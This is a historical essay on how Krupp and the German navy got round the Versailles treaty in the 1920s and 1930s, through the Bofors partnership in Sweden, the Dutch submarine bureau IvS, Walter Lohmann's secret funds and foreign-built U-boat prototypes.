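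The prosecution texts disagree about the date and wording of Gustav Krupp's own article. An American filing of 1945, reproduced on PHDN, dates it to March 1940. In its version, he writes of keeping Krupp as an armament plant "even if in camouflaged form". The prosecutors of 1947 dated the article to 1941 and quoted the corresponding sentence without those words. The difference in wording may come from the translation or the choice of extracts, but it is a reason not to rely on his exact phrasing.

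Krupp also took care over how the public saw its past, the subject of Roelevink's *Geschichtspolitik als Unternehmenskommunikation* (2023). In December 1942, Krupp's managers met to discuss a book about the firm's arms work. The most detailed account of Bofors comes from a history that the artillery department compiled in 1943.

The prosecutors then chose which of these papers to quote. Defence lawyers complained, in a session transcribed by Harvard Law School Library, that the authorities had confiscated all of Krupp's files, probably several thousand documents, and had given the defence only about 150. The judges dismissed the aggressive-war charges before the defence presented its evidence on them, according to one judge's opinion reproduced by the Mazal Library, an archive of trial records. Krupp's managers therefore never had to explain in detail, under those charges, what they had written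 about Versailles.

Epkenhans confirms the main facts from the company archive, including the agreement of January 1922 and a contract with Bofors. Krupp's accounts are fairly reliable on such matters but much weaker on motives and costs. Epkenhans argues that the firm's willingness to break the treaty does not by itself prove that it was planning a war of aggression.

### The agreement with Bofors

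Bofors, based at Karlskoga in central Sweden, was the country's leading gunmaker. It had driven its main Swedish competitor out of business before the war, but it was small beside Krupp. According to Project Runeberg's *Iron and Steel in Sweden*, a 1920 industry survey, Bofors had share capital of 13.5 million kronor and produced goods worth 20 million kronor a year.

Krupp and Bofors began to cooperate in 1919, when Krupp saw that its gun production was about to end. Krupp gave Bofors its knowledge of steel-making, especially for guns, and a licence to copy some of its artillery designs. The licence excluded designs the German government classed as secret, which suggests officials at least knew of the transfer. In return, Bofors promised to let Krupp employees into its works at any time and give them whatever information they wanted.

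In September 1919 Bofors took over Krupp's contracts to supply guns to the Netherlands and Denmark, which the treaty would soon prevent Krupp from fulfilling. Saab, the Swedish group that inherited part of Bofors, says in its company history *Artillery pieces and combat vehicles* that Bofors offered to take the orders. But Krupp's artillery department described the whole arrangement as its own plan for gaining experience abroad. Both accounts could be true, since the firms wanted much the same thing.

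A further contract in 1921 detailed how Krupp and Bofors would exchange military technology. Bofors also agreed not to sell weapons based on Krupp designs to Britain, the United States, France, Italy or Japan. This gave Krupp a contractual say over Bofors's exports, much as Vickers had at La Spezia.

Krupp gave the Defence Ministry in Berlin what its staff had learned from designing and testing the guns for the Dutch and Danish orders. It also brought German officers to Karlskoga several times to inspect guns and ammunition and watch firing tests. Bofors made experimental ammunition for armoured vehicles, and German officers were present when it was fired.

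Most of this probably fell outside the treaty, since the tests took place in Sweden and an officer watching a Swedish gun being tested was not training a foreign army. The legal position changed once a designer in Spandau or Berlin used the results to design arms.

How much the German army gained is harder to determine. Krupp's artillery department called the relationship "beneficial" for developing army guns, but the passages on Bofors that the prosecutors quoted do not name a German gun that resulted from it. A memorandum on the planned book, in Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants*, describes the purpose more modestly as "observing activities in that field in the rest of the world". Epkenhans thinks German firms abroad could develop new military technology only on a very small scale.

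General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, spent five days in the Ruhr in November 1925, mainly to visit Krupp. According to the prosecutors, he learned there of the firm's close relations with Bofors. It is odd that he was still learning of them six years after the cooperation began if the Swedish results had been important to the army. He may have already known the outline and heard only the details at Essen.

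According to the Swedish website SPHF, Bofors bought tank turrets from another Swedish company, Landsverk, and these armed three light tanks that Krupp tested in 1930 at Kama, the secret German tank school in the Soviet Union. Swedish officers visited Krupp in January 1931, so information was also passing from Germany to Sweden.

The clearest benefit was probably to Krupp's staff, some of whom worked in Sweden until 1935 and could practise on guns that the firm was not allowed to make in Germany.

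### A third of the shares

From 1920 Krupp also owned 31.8 per cent of Bofors, a stake with a face value of about 4.3 million kronor. This was unusual for a German firm at the time. Schröter (1988) explains in *Risk and Control in Multinational Enterprise* that German industry had lost nearly all its overseas holdings and was very short of capital, and that it tried to replace direct investment abroad mainly with cartels and other arrangements that needed less money. Krupp had a long-term contract as well as the shares.

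A Swedish law of 1916 barred foreigners from owning more than 20 per cent of a Swedish company. Krupp held its Bofors shares through a Swedish subsidiary, AB Boforsintressenter, so the registered shareholder was Swedish although its owner was in Essen. The law evidently did not prevent this, either because it applied only to the registered owner or because nobody enforced it against the parent company.

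The Swedish government supported the industrial cooperation, including the transfer of orders and the 1921 agreement. It is less certain that the government also approved of Krupp owning more of Bofors than the law allowed. It had good reason not to examine the holding closely, because Sweden was getting a stronger arms industry at little public expense.

Krupp's shares in Bofors probably mattered less than its agreements with the company. The right to enter the works, the exchange of results and the export restriction all came from those agreements, which did not depend on the size of Krupp's holding. If Sweden had enforced its ownership limit in 1920, Krupp would have had to sell about 12 per cent of Bofors, but its engineers could still have gone to Karlskoga. The larger holding presumably gave Krupp more assurance that Bofors would honour the agreements.

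### What Bofors and Sweden gained

Saab dates Bofors's rise as an international arms company to the 1920s and cites the cooperation with Krupp as an important reason. The orders Bofors took over included a large one for naval guns from the Dutch navy and another for field guns for the Dutch colonies. Krupp engineers supplied drawings and expertise, which Saab credits with a leap in Bofors's technology.

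Mountain guns, which crews could take apart and load onto mules, show how this worked. Bofors had never made one. In 1919–20 Krupp designed a 75-millimetre model, far smaller than the guns it could lawfully make at Essen, and licensed it to Bofors. After trials of a prototype on Java, the Dutch ordered 30 guns and 27,000 rounds in 1923. Bofors also had to supply the carts and pack saddles, so it opened a saddler's workshop and bought donkeys and mules. Turkey ordered 184 guns in 1928 and 48 more in 1932, and China, Iran and Switzerland also bought them. By the early 1930s Bofors employed about 2,800 people.

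For most of the 1920s, foreign customers were the main source of support for this work on field guns. The Swedish army had adopted a Bofors howitzer in 1910 and took hardly any new Bofors guns until about 1930. Exports helped keep the factory and its designers ready for the large Swedish orders that came later. When war broke out in 1939, the government requisitioned most of the roughly 400 guns that Bofors was making for foreign customers. During the war, the company supplied about 5,500 guns to the army and 750 to the navy.

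Krupp does not deserve credit for all of these weapons. The best known, the 40-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, grew out of work for the Swedish navy, which began involving Bofors in air defence after a parliamentary decision in 1925. Bofors had also made heavy naval guns long before Krupp became involved with the company.

### Army guns and naval guns

Most of the evidence that Bofors helped German rearmament concerns the army. The January 1922 agreement covered field-gun calibres, ammunition and vehicles, and Krupp's artillery department wrote that the Swedish connection had benefited the army's artillery. The tests with ammunition for armoured vehicles and the turrets for light tanks were also army work.

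This is limited evidence about the navy. The artillery department's history, whose full German title Epkenhans gives, is about the development of army guns, so there was little reason for it to discuss naval ones. The Dutch navy's order gave Krupp's engineers a chance to keep up their experience with ships' guns, and the Defence Ministry, which received the results, was responsible for the navy as well as the army. Some of this knowledge may therefore have reached the Reichsmarine, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

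The navy also needed Bofors less than the army did. At Essen, Krupp could lawfully make the heavy guns that the largest replacement warships carried. For submarines, the navy and the shipyards, including Krupp's yard at Kiel, turned to the Netherlands.

### The Swedish law of 1935

In 1935 Sweden banned foreign ownership of its arms companies. Time's *World War*, a wartime magazine report, describes the law as an attempt by the foreign minister, Rickard Sandler, to stop foreigners from controlling Swedish industry through "dummy corporations", with Krupp's one-third stake in Bofors as the main target. The law addressed the weakness of the 1916 limit, which had been evaded through a Swedish holding company.

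Just before the law passed, Krupp sold its shares to a Swedish group led by the industrialist Axel Wenner-Gren, who had long been on good terms with Krupp, and wound up Boforsintressenter. Krupp and Bofors also cancelled their contract, and Krupp's staff went home to Essen. The aircraft maker Junkers had to give up a manufacturing affiliate in Sweden at about the same time, although Germans remained on the boards of other large Swedish companies.

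Krupp's artillery department gave the new law as the reason for ending the contract, but the law cannot be the whole explanation. A ban on foreign shareholders does not by itself prevent a Swedish company from using a German licence or admitting German engineers. Krupp also had much less need of Bofors by then. It had been making war material at home in large quantities since 1933, and in March 1935 Germany openly renounced the treaty's military limits. Krupp could now do nearly anything a workshop in Sweden could do at its Essen works, where it had government orders and a much larger staff.

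The law came too late to do much to restrict German rearmament. The same rule in 1920 would have forced Krupp out as a shareholder, but keeping its designers away from Karlskoga would also have required rules on licences and technical exchanges. Swedish ministers were more concerned with their own country's security than with enforcing Versailles, and the law came soon enough for that purpose, since it removed Krupp from the ownership of Sweden's main gunmaker four years before the Second World War.

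## The founding, ownership and funding of the Dutch design bureau IvS, 1920–1928

Germaniawerft, Krupp's yard in Kiel, sold submarine plans to Japan in 1920 with the German navy's approval, before it and other German shipyards set up a submarine bureau in the Netherlands. The plans were for types that Germany had intended to build, and Japan based its "submarine cruisers" on them. The Kawasaki shipyard built these boats under German supervision, led in person by Hans Techel, Germaniawerft's chief submarine designer. A German officer with long experience of submarine warfare joined the trial runs and reported to naval command in Berlin.

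These details come from prosecutors' summary, at the Krupp trial, of *The Fight of the Navy against Versailles*, a secret history the German navy compiled in 1937. Harvard Law School Library publishes the trial transcript. By 1937 naval officers, like Krupp's managers, could win credit by presenting the 1920s as one long preparation for rearmament. An outline of a German naval history on PHDN also dates the preparations for a new U-boat arm to 1920 and lists Japan first among the foreign projects. But at the time, the sale may have been mainly a way for a yard without submarine orders to earn money from drawings it already had.

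Techel had taken over submarine design at Germaniawerft from the engineer Raimondo d'Equevilley before the war, and he designed many of Germany's wartime U-boats. The navy's own experts were also in Kiel, where, according to Roessler (1997), the technical office of the submarine inspectorate moved into the naval academy building in 1914. A fairly small group of people in Kiel therefore had much of Germany's knowledge of submarine design, and after 1919 neither the navy nor the yard could openly give them submarines to design.

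The sale to Japan was probably lawful in part. The treaty's export ban did not mention designs, and a civilian engineer who supervised construction at Kawasaki was not training a foreign navy. The officer's role at the trials is harder to defend if he gave the Japanese crews any instruction. Germaniawerft would also have broken the treaty if it made any new drawings for the buyer after 10 April 1920, the deadline for unapproved design offices to close. Japan was unlikely to complain, although it was one of the Allied powers that had imposed the treaty.

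### A Dutch company run from Kiel

NV Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw was founded on 21 July 1922. The name means "engineering office for shipbuilding", and NV stands for *naamloze vennootschap*, a Dutch company with share capital. Three German shipbuilders owned it: Germaniawerft, AG Weser in Bremen, and AG Vulcan, which had yards in Stettin and Hamburg. Techel became technical director and Ulrich Blum commercial director.

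A Krupp memorandum written shortly before the founding gave the company's purpose as "the preservation and further implementation of German U-boat experiences". According to the prosecutors, it also made clear that Krupp's link with the company, through Germaniawerft, had to stay strictly secret to hide an obvious breach of Articles 168, 170 and 179. The prosecutors paraphrased this passage rather than quoting it, so the article numbers may have come from them or from Krupp's managers. The list omits Article 191, the ban on submarines. It covers the rules on design offices, exports and Germans who instructed foreign forces, which a submarine bureau working for foreign customers was most likely to break.

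Admiral Paul Behncke, the head of the navy, approved the founding. The navy's aim was slightly different. According to the 1937 history, it wanted "to keep together an efficient German submarine office" and give it practice by working for foreign navies. The plan included paying customers from the start because Germany could not build submarines itself, and the engineers needed their designs built to find out whether the boats dived properly.

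Some accounts credit the idea for IvS to Captain Walter Lohmann, who headed the navy's transport division and later paid many of its secret bills. He may have proposed the company in the spring of 1922, but he did not control the secret funds until early 1923, so he could not have used them to start it. The yards presumably met the first costs themselves, and Germaniawerft gave the company a place to work.

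IvS was registered in the Netherlands but operated from Kiel for its first three years. This was legally risky, because the design work was done in Germany, where Allied naval inspectors could visit until September 1924. The Dutch registration did give the engineers a foreign name under which to approach customers, and it helped to hide Krupp's part in the business.

### The Turkish order and the move to The Hague

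IvS planned to support itself with design fees. It agreed with two Dutch shipyards, Fijenoord in Rotterdam and De Schelde in Flushing, that it would receive a large fee, 25 per cent of the construction cost, for each submarine they built to its plans. IvS negotiated with Argentina, Italy, Estonia and Spain, sometimes at prices below the market, but none of them placed a firm order and the company almost went bankrupt.

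In the spring of 1925 Turkey ordered two 500-ton submarines from Fijenoord. IvS then opened an office in The Hague, on the corner of the Wagenstraat and the Gedempte Burgwal, which it kept until 1945. According to one account, a staff of eleven moved there from Kiel. Another account gives twelve engineers, including Techel. The lower figure may leave out Techel, the director.

Legal formalities with the Dutch government had also delayed the opening, but three years is a long time for formalities, and the lack of work was probably the bigger reason the engineers stayed at home. Without customers, the company had little reason to rent offices abroad and move a dozen families.

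The submarine designers stayed in Kiel throughout the naval inspections and left Germany the year after the naval commission had gone, so fear of the Allied inspectors does not explain the timing either. Krupp's gun designers, by contrast, worked in Berlin while the military inspectors were in Essen and returned home after the inspectors left.

The Netherlands was a favourable place for a German naval business. Its armed forces had bought nearly 2,000 guns from Krupp between 1859 and 1913, making the country Krupp's sixth-largest foreign customer (Nuijt, 2026, *Hoe het Duitse Krupp de defensie van Nederlands-Indië in zijn greep had*). Around 1910 a parliamentary inquiry into this dependence found no evidence of bribery but criticised former Dutch officers who had gone to work for Krupp. Nuijt adds that before 1914 the country's political and military elites looked mainly to Germany. He is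 writing about artillery, but officers who had spent their careers with Krupp guns were unlikely to be troubled by a few Krupp engineers in The Hague.

### Lohmann's secret funds

By the time of the Turkish order, the German navy was supporting IvS with money kept out of its public budget and controlled by Walter Lohmann. He was born in Bremen in 1878, joined the navy in 1897 and worked in naval command from 1918 to 1928, according to the Niedersächsische Bibliographie's *Lohmann, Walter*, an index entry that relies on a 1997 article by Bernd Remmele about Lohmann's secret naval armament. His father had been a director of the shipping line Norddeutscher Lloyd. Lohmann spent the war in logistics and made his name afterwards by negotiating over German merchant ships and bringing prisoners of war home. He took charge of the transport division in October 1920, and early in 1923 Behncke gave him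 control of the navy's "black" funds.

Most of the money came from scrap. In 1919 and 1920 the Allies ordered Germany to break up warships and submarines, and the navy kept the proceeds. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a study based on captured naval files and German cabinet papers, puts the proceeds at $25 million or more. Another $2.5 million was the navy's share of money granted to the armed forces when French troops occupied the Ruhr, and smaller sources brought in about $2.25 million. The treaty limited the use of metal and machinery from the broken-up ships but did not restrict how Germany spent the money from selling them.

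Lohmann usually used a bank, the Berliner Bankverein, to pay the projects his division supported. He bought a controlling interest in the bank for this purpose in March 1925. The navy assigned one inspector, whom Lohmann chose, to audit the funds. The inspector could catch careless book-keeping but had no authority to question whether a payment was sensible.

He also set up companies to own things the navy could not admit to having. One of them, Navis, was the registered owner of speedboats fitted with torpedo tubes. In a 1926 memorandum, his office planned to raise long-term loans for more such work. Officials would tell only the defence and finance ministers about each loan, and only orally. A department head would then sign the agreement, and the navy would hide the repayments under a budget heading that auditors found hard to check. The papers referred to submarines as a kind of underwater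 auxiliary vehicle.

The CIA study rates Lohmann's submarine and aircraft projects as mostly sound and important for the later navy and air force. But by about 1926 he believed he could refill the shrinking fund through business, and he was very bad at business. He backed a company that hoped to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. A third, the Berliner Bacon Company, tried to take the British bacon market from the Danes and was bankrupt by the middle of 1927.

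### What the navy put into IvS

Lohmann provided 1 million Reichsmarks, about $240,000, so the Turkish submarines could go ahead at a competitive price. Naval command agreed to have them built below cost, partly because it doubted whether Turkey could pay. Representatives of the navy, IvS and Turkey settled the financing at a meeting on 8 June 1925. Blum kept Lohmann informed of the negotiations, as did an employee of the Otwi-Werke, a company whose Berlin office Lohmann used for discreet financial business.

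The three shipyards responded by asking to leave the venture. German industry was short of money in 1925, and the shipyards' representatives told naval command that they could no longer afford to take part. This left the navy carrying the risk of a company it did not officially own.

Lohmann created Mentor Bilanz in 1925 to manage the navy's interest in IvS. The firm handled submarine contracts and was the channel between IvS and naval headquarters, although its name suggests an accountancy firm (*Bilanz* is German for "balance sheet"). It also held 28 per cent of the shares in IvS for the navy. Robert Moraht, a naval officer, ran Mentor Bilanz.

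The navy held only a minority stake, so a majority-ownership rule could have applied to IvS only through the German yards' shares, and only if it counted those shares together. The navy had more influence than its stake suggests, because IvS could not easily refuse a shareholder that had paid to win the bureau's first order and would bear the loss if the customer defaulted.

Meanwhile, in December 1925, Lohmann arranged an option to buy 51 per cent of AG Weser, one of the other owners, for 3.3 million marks at any time in the next five years. Late in 1926 he decided to exercise it. If he had completed the purchase, the navy would have secretly controlled a Bremen shipyard that had helped to found the Dutch company. An investigator would have had to trace the holding through a bank in Bremen and a register in the Netherlands.

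The navy also directed the design work. At the end of 1925 it set up a submarine department under Rear Admiral Arno Spindler, which supervised IvS from within naval command. A file from the navy's submarine desk, described in the Bundesarchiv's *Neubau*, begins on 9 January 1926. It includes a memorandum on small submarines that yards could build quickly, changes made that year to a submarine building programme, and military requirements, based on wartime experience, for small and medium boats. Germany had no submarines at the time and was not allowed any. The Reichsmarine told IvS which types it would want in future, and the bureau tried to sell similar boats to its customers, who had needs of their own.

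Lohmann also looked for customers. He had raised submarine cooperation with Soviet leaders as early as October 1921, and in June 1926 a German delegation agreed to help the Soviet navy with construction. Moscow withdrew that December, saying it lacked the money to build to German designs. One account says a Soviet contract worth 30 to 50 million Reichsmarks made IvS financially secure in 1925. This is hard to believe, because the two sides were still negotiating a year later and then failed to agree. IvS did receive the much smaller Turkish order.

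IvS cost Lohmann little compared with some of his other interests. Between 1924 and 1927 he provided the Phoebus Film Company with more than $2.5 million in grants and guaranteed loans, roughly ten times what he provided for the Turkish submarines.

### The exposure of 1927 and 1928

Lohmann's involvement with the film company Phoebus led to his downfall. He wanted it to make patriotic films and hoped to place naval agents in its foreign offices. One of its directors was a close friend of his, and the company paid another friend, Else Ektimov, 1,000 marks a month for doing no work, but the investigators found that he had not taken official money for himself. Phoebus kept losing money, and early in 1927 Lohmann signed guarantees for two more loans in the name of the Reich without telling his superiors.

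Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, began to wonder how Phoebus stayed in business. A former director who had left on bad terms told him about the guarantees, and Wenkel published the story on 8 and 9 August 1927. He wrongly believed the navy was using Phoebus to strengthen the political right, and he mentioned Lohmann's payments to a boatyard only as help for industries that might be useful in wartime.

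His articles did, however, name the Berliner Bankverein. Anyone who followed the bank's payments could have found most of the secret projects, and its other shareholders were already angry about the losses on bacon. Wilhelm Marx's cabinet quickly suspended Lohmann, put a retired Prussian judicial official in charge of his office, pressured the newspaper and asked party leaders to keep quiet. In March 1928 Marx published a report that covered only Phoebus's finances.

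The government still had to ask the Reichstag to cover the losses, and the Reichstag voted 26 million Reichsmarks. Otto Gessler, the defence minister, resigned in January 1928, and the navy's commander, Hans Zenker, left later that year. In the debates, only the Communist deputy Ernst Schneller accused the navy of breaking the treaty. He correctly connected Lohmann with submarine construction in Spain, but then claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping in order to prepare a joint attack on the Soviet Union, and few people took him seriously.

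Lohmann retired on a reduced pension at the end of March 1928. A court martial would have exposed what the cabinet wanted to hide. He died in Rome two years later, with little money left.

The navy kept supporting IvS after the scandal. In November 1927 the cabinet decided to create a commission to approve all the armed forces' secret projects. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national audit office. A budget officer took over the navy's secret money but could not start projects himself. According to the CIA study, spending on illegal operations rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

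The study describes these later operations as considerably larger than Lohmann's, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate of his fund. Nearly $30 million spent between 1923 and 1927 would be more than $6 million a year. The scrap sales may have raised less than the study suggests, or so much may have gone on films, bacon and bad loans that the armament work was modest.

Lohmann hid a good deal from ministers, but most of his projects began with his superiors' agreement, and ministers had signed one of the Phoebus guarantees in 1926. The outline on PHDN therefore understates the ministers' responsibility when it describes the period up to the Lohmann case as one of armament "behind the back of the Reich Government". After November 1927 ministers could no longer claim ignorance, because the finance minister sat on the commission that approved the spending.

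### Where the engineers worked

Accounts differ on where IvS designed its submarines. One account, which cites Remmele, places the work in the offices of the three German yards. Others describe Techel and his team drawing up the plans in The Hague, and the prosecutors in the Krupp case also spoke of designs that IvS had developed in Holland.

The dates settle part of the disagreement, because IvS had no working office in the Netherlands until 1925. It must therefore have done any earlier design work for Argentina or Estonia in Germany, mostly in Kiel. From 1925 its chief designer, Techel, and about a dozen colleagues were in The Hague. A man of his standing is unlikely to have moved there just to forward other people's drawings.

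It is still unclear how much work the German yards continued to do after the move. A dozen engineers could choose a submarine's dimensions, calculate its stability and hull strength, and draw its general arrangement, but builders also need many detailed drawings of tanks, pipes, valves and fittings. The Dutch yards could have made some of these, and IvS gradually hired more German and Dutch staff, but the owners in Kiel, Bremen and Hamburg had experienced draughtsmen and old U-boat plans. Most likely, the office in The Hague led the design and the German yards helped when needed.

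Where IvS's design work was done affects how far the bureau broke the treaty. Under Article 168, the work in Kiel before 1925 was almost certainly a breach, as was any detailed drawing that a German yard did later. If drawings were passing between Germany and the Netherlands, IvS was only partly abroad for the purposes of the treaty, even though it was formally a Dutch company.

### A front or a working company?

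The Nuremberg prosecutors called IvS a "dummy Dutch company", but the CIA study calls it a highly successful design bureau and uses "dummy" only for Mentor Bilanz. Sebastian de Groot (2021), in *Ein Wolf im Schafspelz* ("A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing"), describes covert German-Dutch arms production, which treats the Dutch as partners as well as hosts.

IvS was a front company throughout the 1920s. Krupp kept its connection secret, and the Reichsmarine held its shares in IvS through a firm with a misleading name. Foreign customers might easily have known that the engineers were German, since their wartime record was the best reason to hire them, but would have found it much harder to learn that the navy was subsidising the price and choosing the submarine types.

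IvS did, however, design ships, as it claimed. Fijenoord built the Turkish submarines to its plans in Rotterdam, and yards in Spain and Finland later built from IvS designs too. In the late 1920s the bureau also designed two coastal defence ships for Finland, which did little to preserve submarine skills and looks like ordinary trade. Mentor Bilanz, by contrast, seems to have had no business apart from the navy's.

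The Dutch also benefited from the company. Its Dutch engineers learned from some of the most experienced submarine designers in Europe, and the shipyards gained export orders that they might not have won alone. The Dutch navy later turned to IvS when it planned a class of battlecruisers in the late 1930s, which suggests that the bureau did not exist only on paper.

From 1922 to 1925 IvS was little more than a Dutch name for a group of engineers in a Kiel shipyard, with no orders and hardly any income. After 1925, with the move from Kiel, it became a small engineering firm with an office, a payroll and a customer. It was still not a commercial success, as its private owners wanted to leave just as the first order arrived, and the boats sold for less than they cost to build. Without Lohmann's million marks and the navy's willingness to take a loss on the Turkish boats, IvS would probably have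 closed in 1925, before its engineers had left Kiel.

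## From submarines built for foreign navies to the German U-boats of 1935

The two Turkish submarines that kept IvS in business in 1925 closely followed a wartime U-boat design. In 1935 the German navy put twelve submarines into service in about three months. Its officers gave much of the credit to submarines that IvS had helped design for foreign customers. Yards in the Netherlands, Finland and Spain built eight of these between 1925 and 1934.

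| Boat | Yard | Buyer | Who paid | German type that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boats of 500 tons | Fijenoord, Rotterdam | Turkey | Turkey, with a German subsidy | None directly |
| *Vetehinen*, *Vesihiisi* and *Iku-Turso*, about 500 tons | Crichton-Vulcan, Turku | Finland | Finland | Type VII, by some accounts |
| *Saukko*, 100 tons | Sandviken, Helsinki | Finland | Finland | None |
| E-1, about 750 tons | Echevarrieta, Cádiz | Turkey, after Spain dropped out | Mostly the German navy | Type I |
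| *Vesikko*, about 250 tons | Crichton-Vulcan, Turku | Finland, after the trials | The German navy, until Finland bought the boat | Type II |

IvS also worked on three submarines for Sweden and later received an order from Romania, but neither project seems to have led to a German type.

### The Turkish and Finnish boats

Rössler (1997), in *Die deutschen Uboot-Konstruktionsbüros*, describes the two Rotterdam boats as slightly altered versions of the UB III, a medium-sized type from the First World War. The designers probably learned little from them, but German submariners gained boats to operate. Werner Fürbringer, a former U-boat officer, captained the trials in 1927 and 1928, and a retired naval engineer named Hülsmann ran the machinery. Both men then went to Turkey as advisers and stayed until 1931. Fürbringer trained Turkish crews, which Article 179 was meant to prevent. He later headed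 training at Germany's submarine school.

The naval command in Berlin followed the results. Archivportal-D's catalogue entry for a 1929–32 command file, *Unterseebootssachen*, lists remarks on the two Turkish boats and a report on Finnish ones.

The Finnish orders came through Karl Bartenbach, who had led the U-boats based in Flanders during the war. Starting in 1921, he tried unsuccessfully to interest Argentina in German designs, and in 1924 he became a naval adviser in Finland. Finland then ordered three boats of 496 tons and the much smaller *Saukko*, which it planned to use on Lake Ladoga. According to the German navy's secret 1937 history, Bartenbach had these boats built "for the German navy". This is either a mistake or a boast, because Finland ordered the boats under its own naval law and kept them.

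Hans Schottky, a retired officer who handled submarine matters for naval command, served as captain for some of the Finnish trials. The engineer Papenberg ran the technical side of every trial. A few serving German officers also took part, which gave them their first chance since the war to learn to operate a submarine at sea.

The three larger Finnish boats, the *Vetehinen* class, presumably influenced the Type VII, the most numerous German U-boat of the Second World War, which was of similar size and came from the same designers. Some accounts go further and call them prototypes of the Type VII, but the evidence for this is thin. Rössler traces the Type VII to two German designs from the end of the First World War, the UF and the UG, and finds that IvS had a draft of it by early 1934. The navy's history names a model for the Type I and another for the Type II, but none for the first Type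 VII boats.

### E-1 at Cádiz

The navy planned E-1 for its own needs from the start. In May 1926 naval command chose three wartime types that German yards would build if the country mobilised. Almost no drawings of one type, the UG, had survived. According to Rössler, the navy therefore asked IvS to design it again and to test the design by having a boat built in a friendly country.

Wilhelm Canaris, a naval officer who later ran German military intelligence, won the support of the Spanish king and of the dictator Miguel Primo de Rivera. The industrialist Horacio Echevarrieta appeared to be the builder, but his yard in Cádiz provided only about a fifth of the boat's value in labour and materials. Echevarrieta was close to bankruptcy and needed a German loan to provide even that. The German navy paid the other four-fifths through IvS. Hans Zenker, then head of the navy, ordered the work to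 go ahead in the autumn of 1927, within a few months of the newspaper articles that ended Lohmann's career.

IvS expanded its staff to about 50 engineers and draughtsmen to design E-1, and Fijenoord prepared the shipbuilding material in Rotterdam. The navy pretended to discharge one of its constructors, Friedrich Schotte, so that he could direct the work in Cádiz. IvS engineers and foremen from the naval dockyard at Wilhelmshaven helped him. E-1 is a much clearer breach of Article 190 than the Turkish boats were, because it had German money, German designers and a German naval constructor in charge.

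The yard launched E-1 in October 1930. Robert Bräutigam, who had attended the trials of Japan's German-designed submarines, led the sea trials from Cádiz and Cartagena the next year. Most of his crew were German officers, engineers, shipbuilding students and foremen who had never served in a submarine. A Spanish naval commission confirmed that the boat met the main technical requirements.

Its most important new feature was the torpedo tube. Older submarines pushed torpedoes out with compressed air, and some of that air rose to the surface and could give away the boat's position. The navy's torpedo research establishment had designed a tube that prevented this, and E-1 was the first boat to test it at sea, where it worked well from the beginning.

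Spain never bought the boat, because the monarchy fell in 1931 and the new republic did not keep the king's promise. In late 1934 the German navy's representative in Madrid arranged the sale of E-1 to Turkey, which commissioned it as the *Gür* in December 1936. The price did not cover the boat's cost, and the navy treated the loss as payment for tested drawings, which it used for U 25 and U 26, the only two Type I boats.

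### The Soviet S class

The same design led to a far larger class in the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers inspected E-1 in 1932. In 1933 another group visited IvS in The Hague and the Bremen shipbuilder Deschimag, which included AG Weser, and attended trials at Cartagena. The Soviet Union bought the design on condition that Deschimag improved it and helped build the first boats. The drawings arrived at the end of 1933.

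A Leningrad yard laid down two submarines in December 1934, using some German equipment. Soviet engineers then adapted the design to take domestic engines and batteries. The Soviet navy completed 40 boats, known as the S class, compared with Germany's two of Type I. The S-class boats sank 82,770 gross register tons of merchant shipping and seven warships, about a third of the tonnage that Soviet submarines sank in the war. In 1945 one of them, S-13, sank the German transports *Wilhelm Gustloff* and *General von Steuben* with heavy loss of life.

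In October 1942 the Finnish submarine *Vesihiisi*, built to an IvS design, torpedoed and sank the Soviet S-7, whose design also originated with IvS. Germany sold that design deliberately but can hardly have intended this result. IvS could not control what a customer did with a design after paying for it.

### *Vesikko* and the Type II

In 1930 Erich Raeder, by then head of the navy, released 1.5 million Reichsmarks to build a 250-ton submarine in Finland. He wanted a type that German industry could prepare in large numbers without attracting attention and then assemble very quickly. The boat had to be small, cheap and simple, but able to fight in the Baltic and the North Sea in any weather.

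Igewit, a Berlin front company that had replaced Mentor Bilanz in 1928, drew up the basic design. Schottky ran its military side, and Friedrich Schürer, a wartime U-boat designer, ran its technical side. They chose fast-running diesel engines that German minesweepers already used. IvS then worked out the details and was told to include only simple and proven equipment. This was the first U-boat designed in Germany since the war that a yard had built. The work in Berlin almost certainly breached Article 168, but by 1930 no Allied inspectors remained to find it.

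IvS ordered the boat from Crichton-Vulcan in October 1930, ostensibly as a commercial prototype. The agreement with the Finnish government did not mention Germany. It gave Finland the first option to buy and allowed a sale only to a League of Nations member with the right to own submarines. Germany, which was paying for the boat, was a member at the time but had no such right, so the agreement excluded it on paper.

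Papenberg supervised construction in Turku with the help of one German foreman. The yard launched the boat, then called CV 707, in May 1933. Fürbringer commanded its trials that summer, and Bräutigam commanded the 1934 trials. Finland took over the boat in August 1934. Its parliament approved the purchase in 1936, and the boat joined the fleet that year as *Vesikko*. According to the navy's history, Finland paid the full value and Germany made no loss.

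The first German boats, U 1 to U 6 of Type IIA, were almost identical to *Vesikko*. Both designs displaced 254 tons on the surface, were 40.9 metres long, and had three bow torpedo tubes and two diesel engines producing a total of 700 horsepower. The main differences were the bridge, which the Finnish navy had wanted built its own way, and the hull. The Finnish yard had riveted much of the hull, while the German yard welded all of it. U 1 entered service just over two years after *Vesikko*'s launch. U 7 to U 24 were somewhat longer and had roughly twice the range.

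*Vesikko* also tested an electric torpedo, which left no trail of bubbles. German companies began working on such a weapon with the Swedish navy in 1927, with the Reichsmarine as a silent partner, and the first test firings took place at Karlskrona in 1929. In Spain, a German engineer employed by Echevarrieta redesigned a 1918 model. A company near Berlin built three examples in 1932, and the trial crew fired them from *Vesikko*. German designers later produced a better torpedo than the Swedish one, but they started with a battery developed during the work in Sweden.

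### What the trials taught

A submarine's drawings give its dimensions and the calculated weight of its parts, but designers need a real boat to learn for certain how fast it dives, whether it holds its depth after firing a torpedo, and whether its valves stay tight under pressure. They can then correct any faults they find.

Testing the design first mattered more than usual because the German navy planned to order parts for 24 small boats before assembling any of them. A mistake in untested drawings could have meant replacing the same part 24 times. With *Vesikko*, the navy could find such mistakes in a single boat, which Finland eventually paid for.

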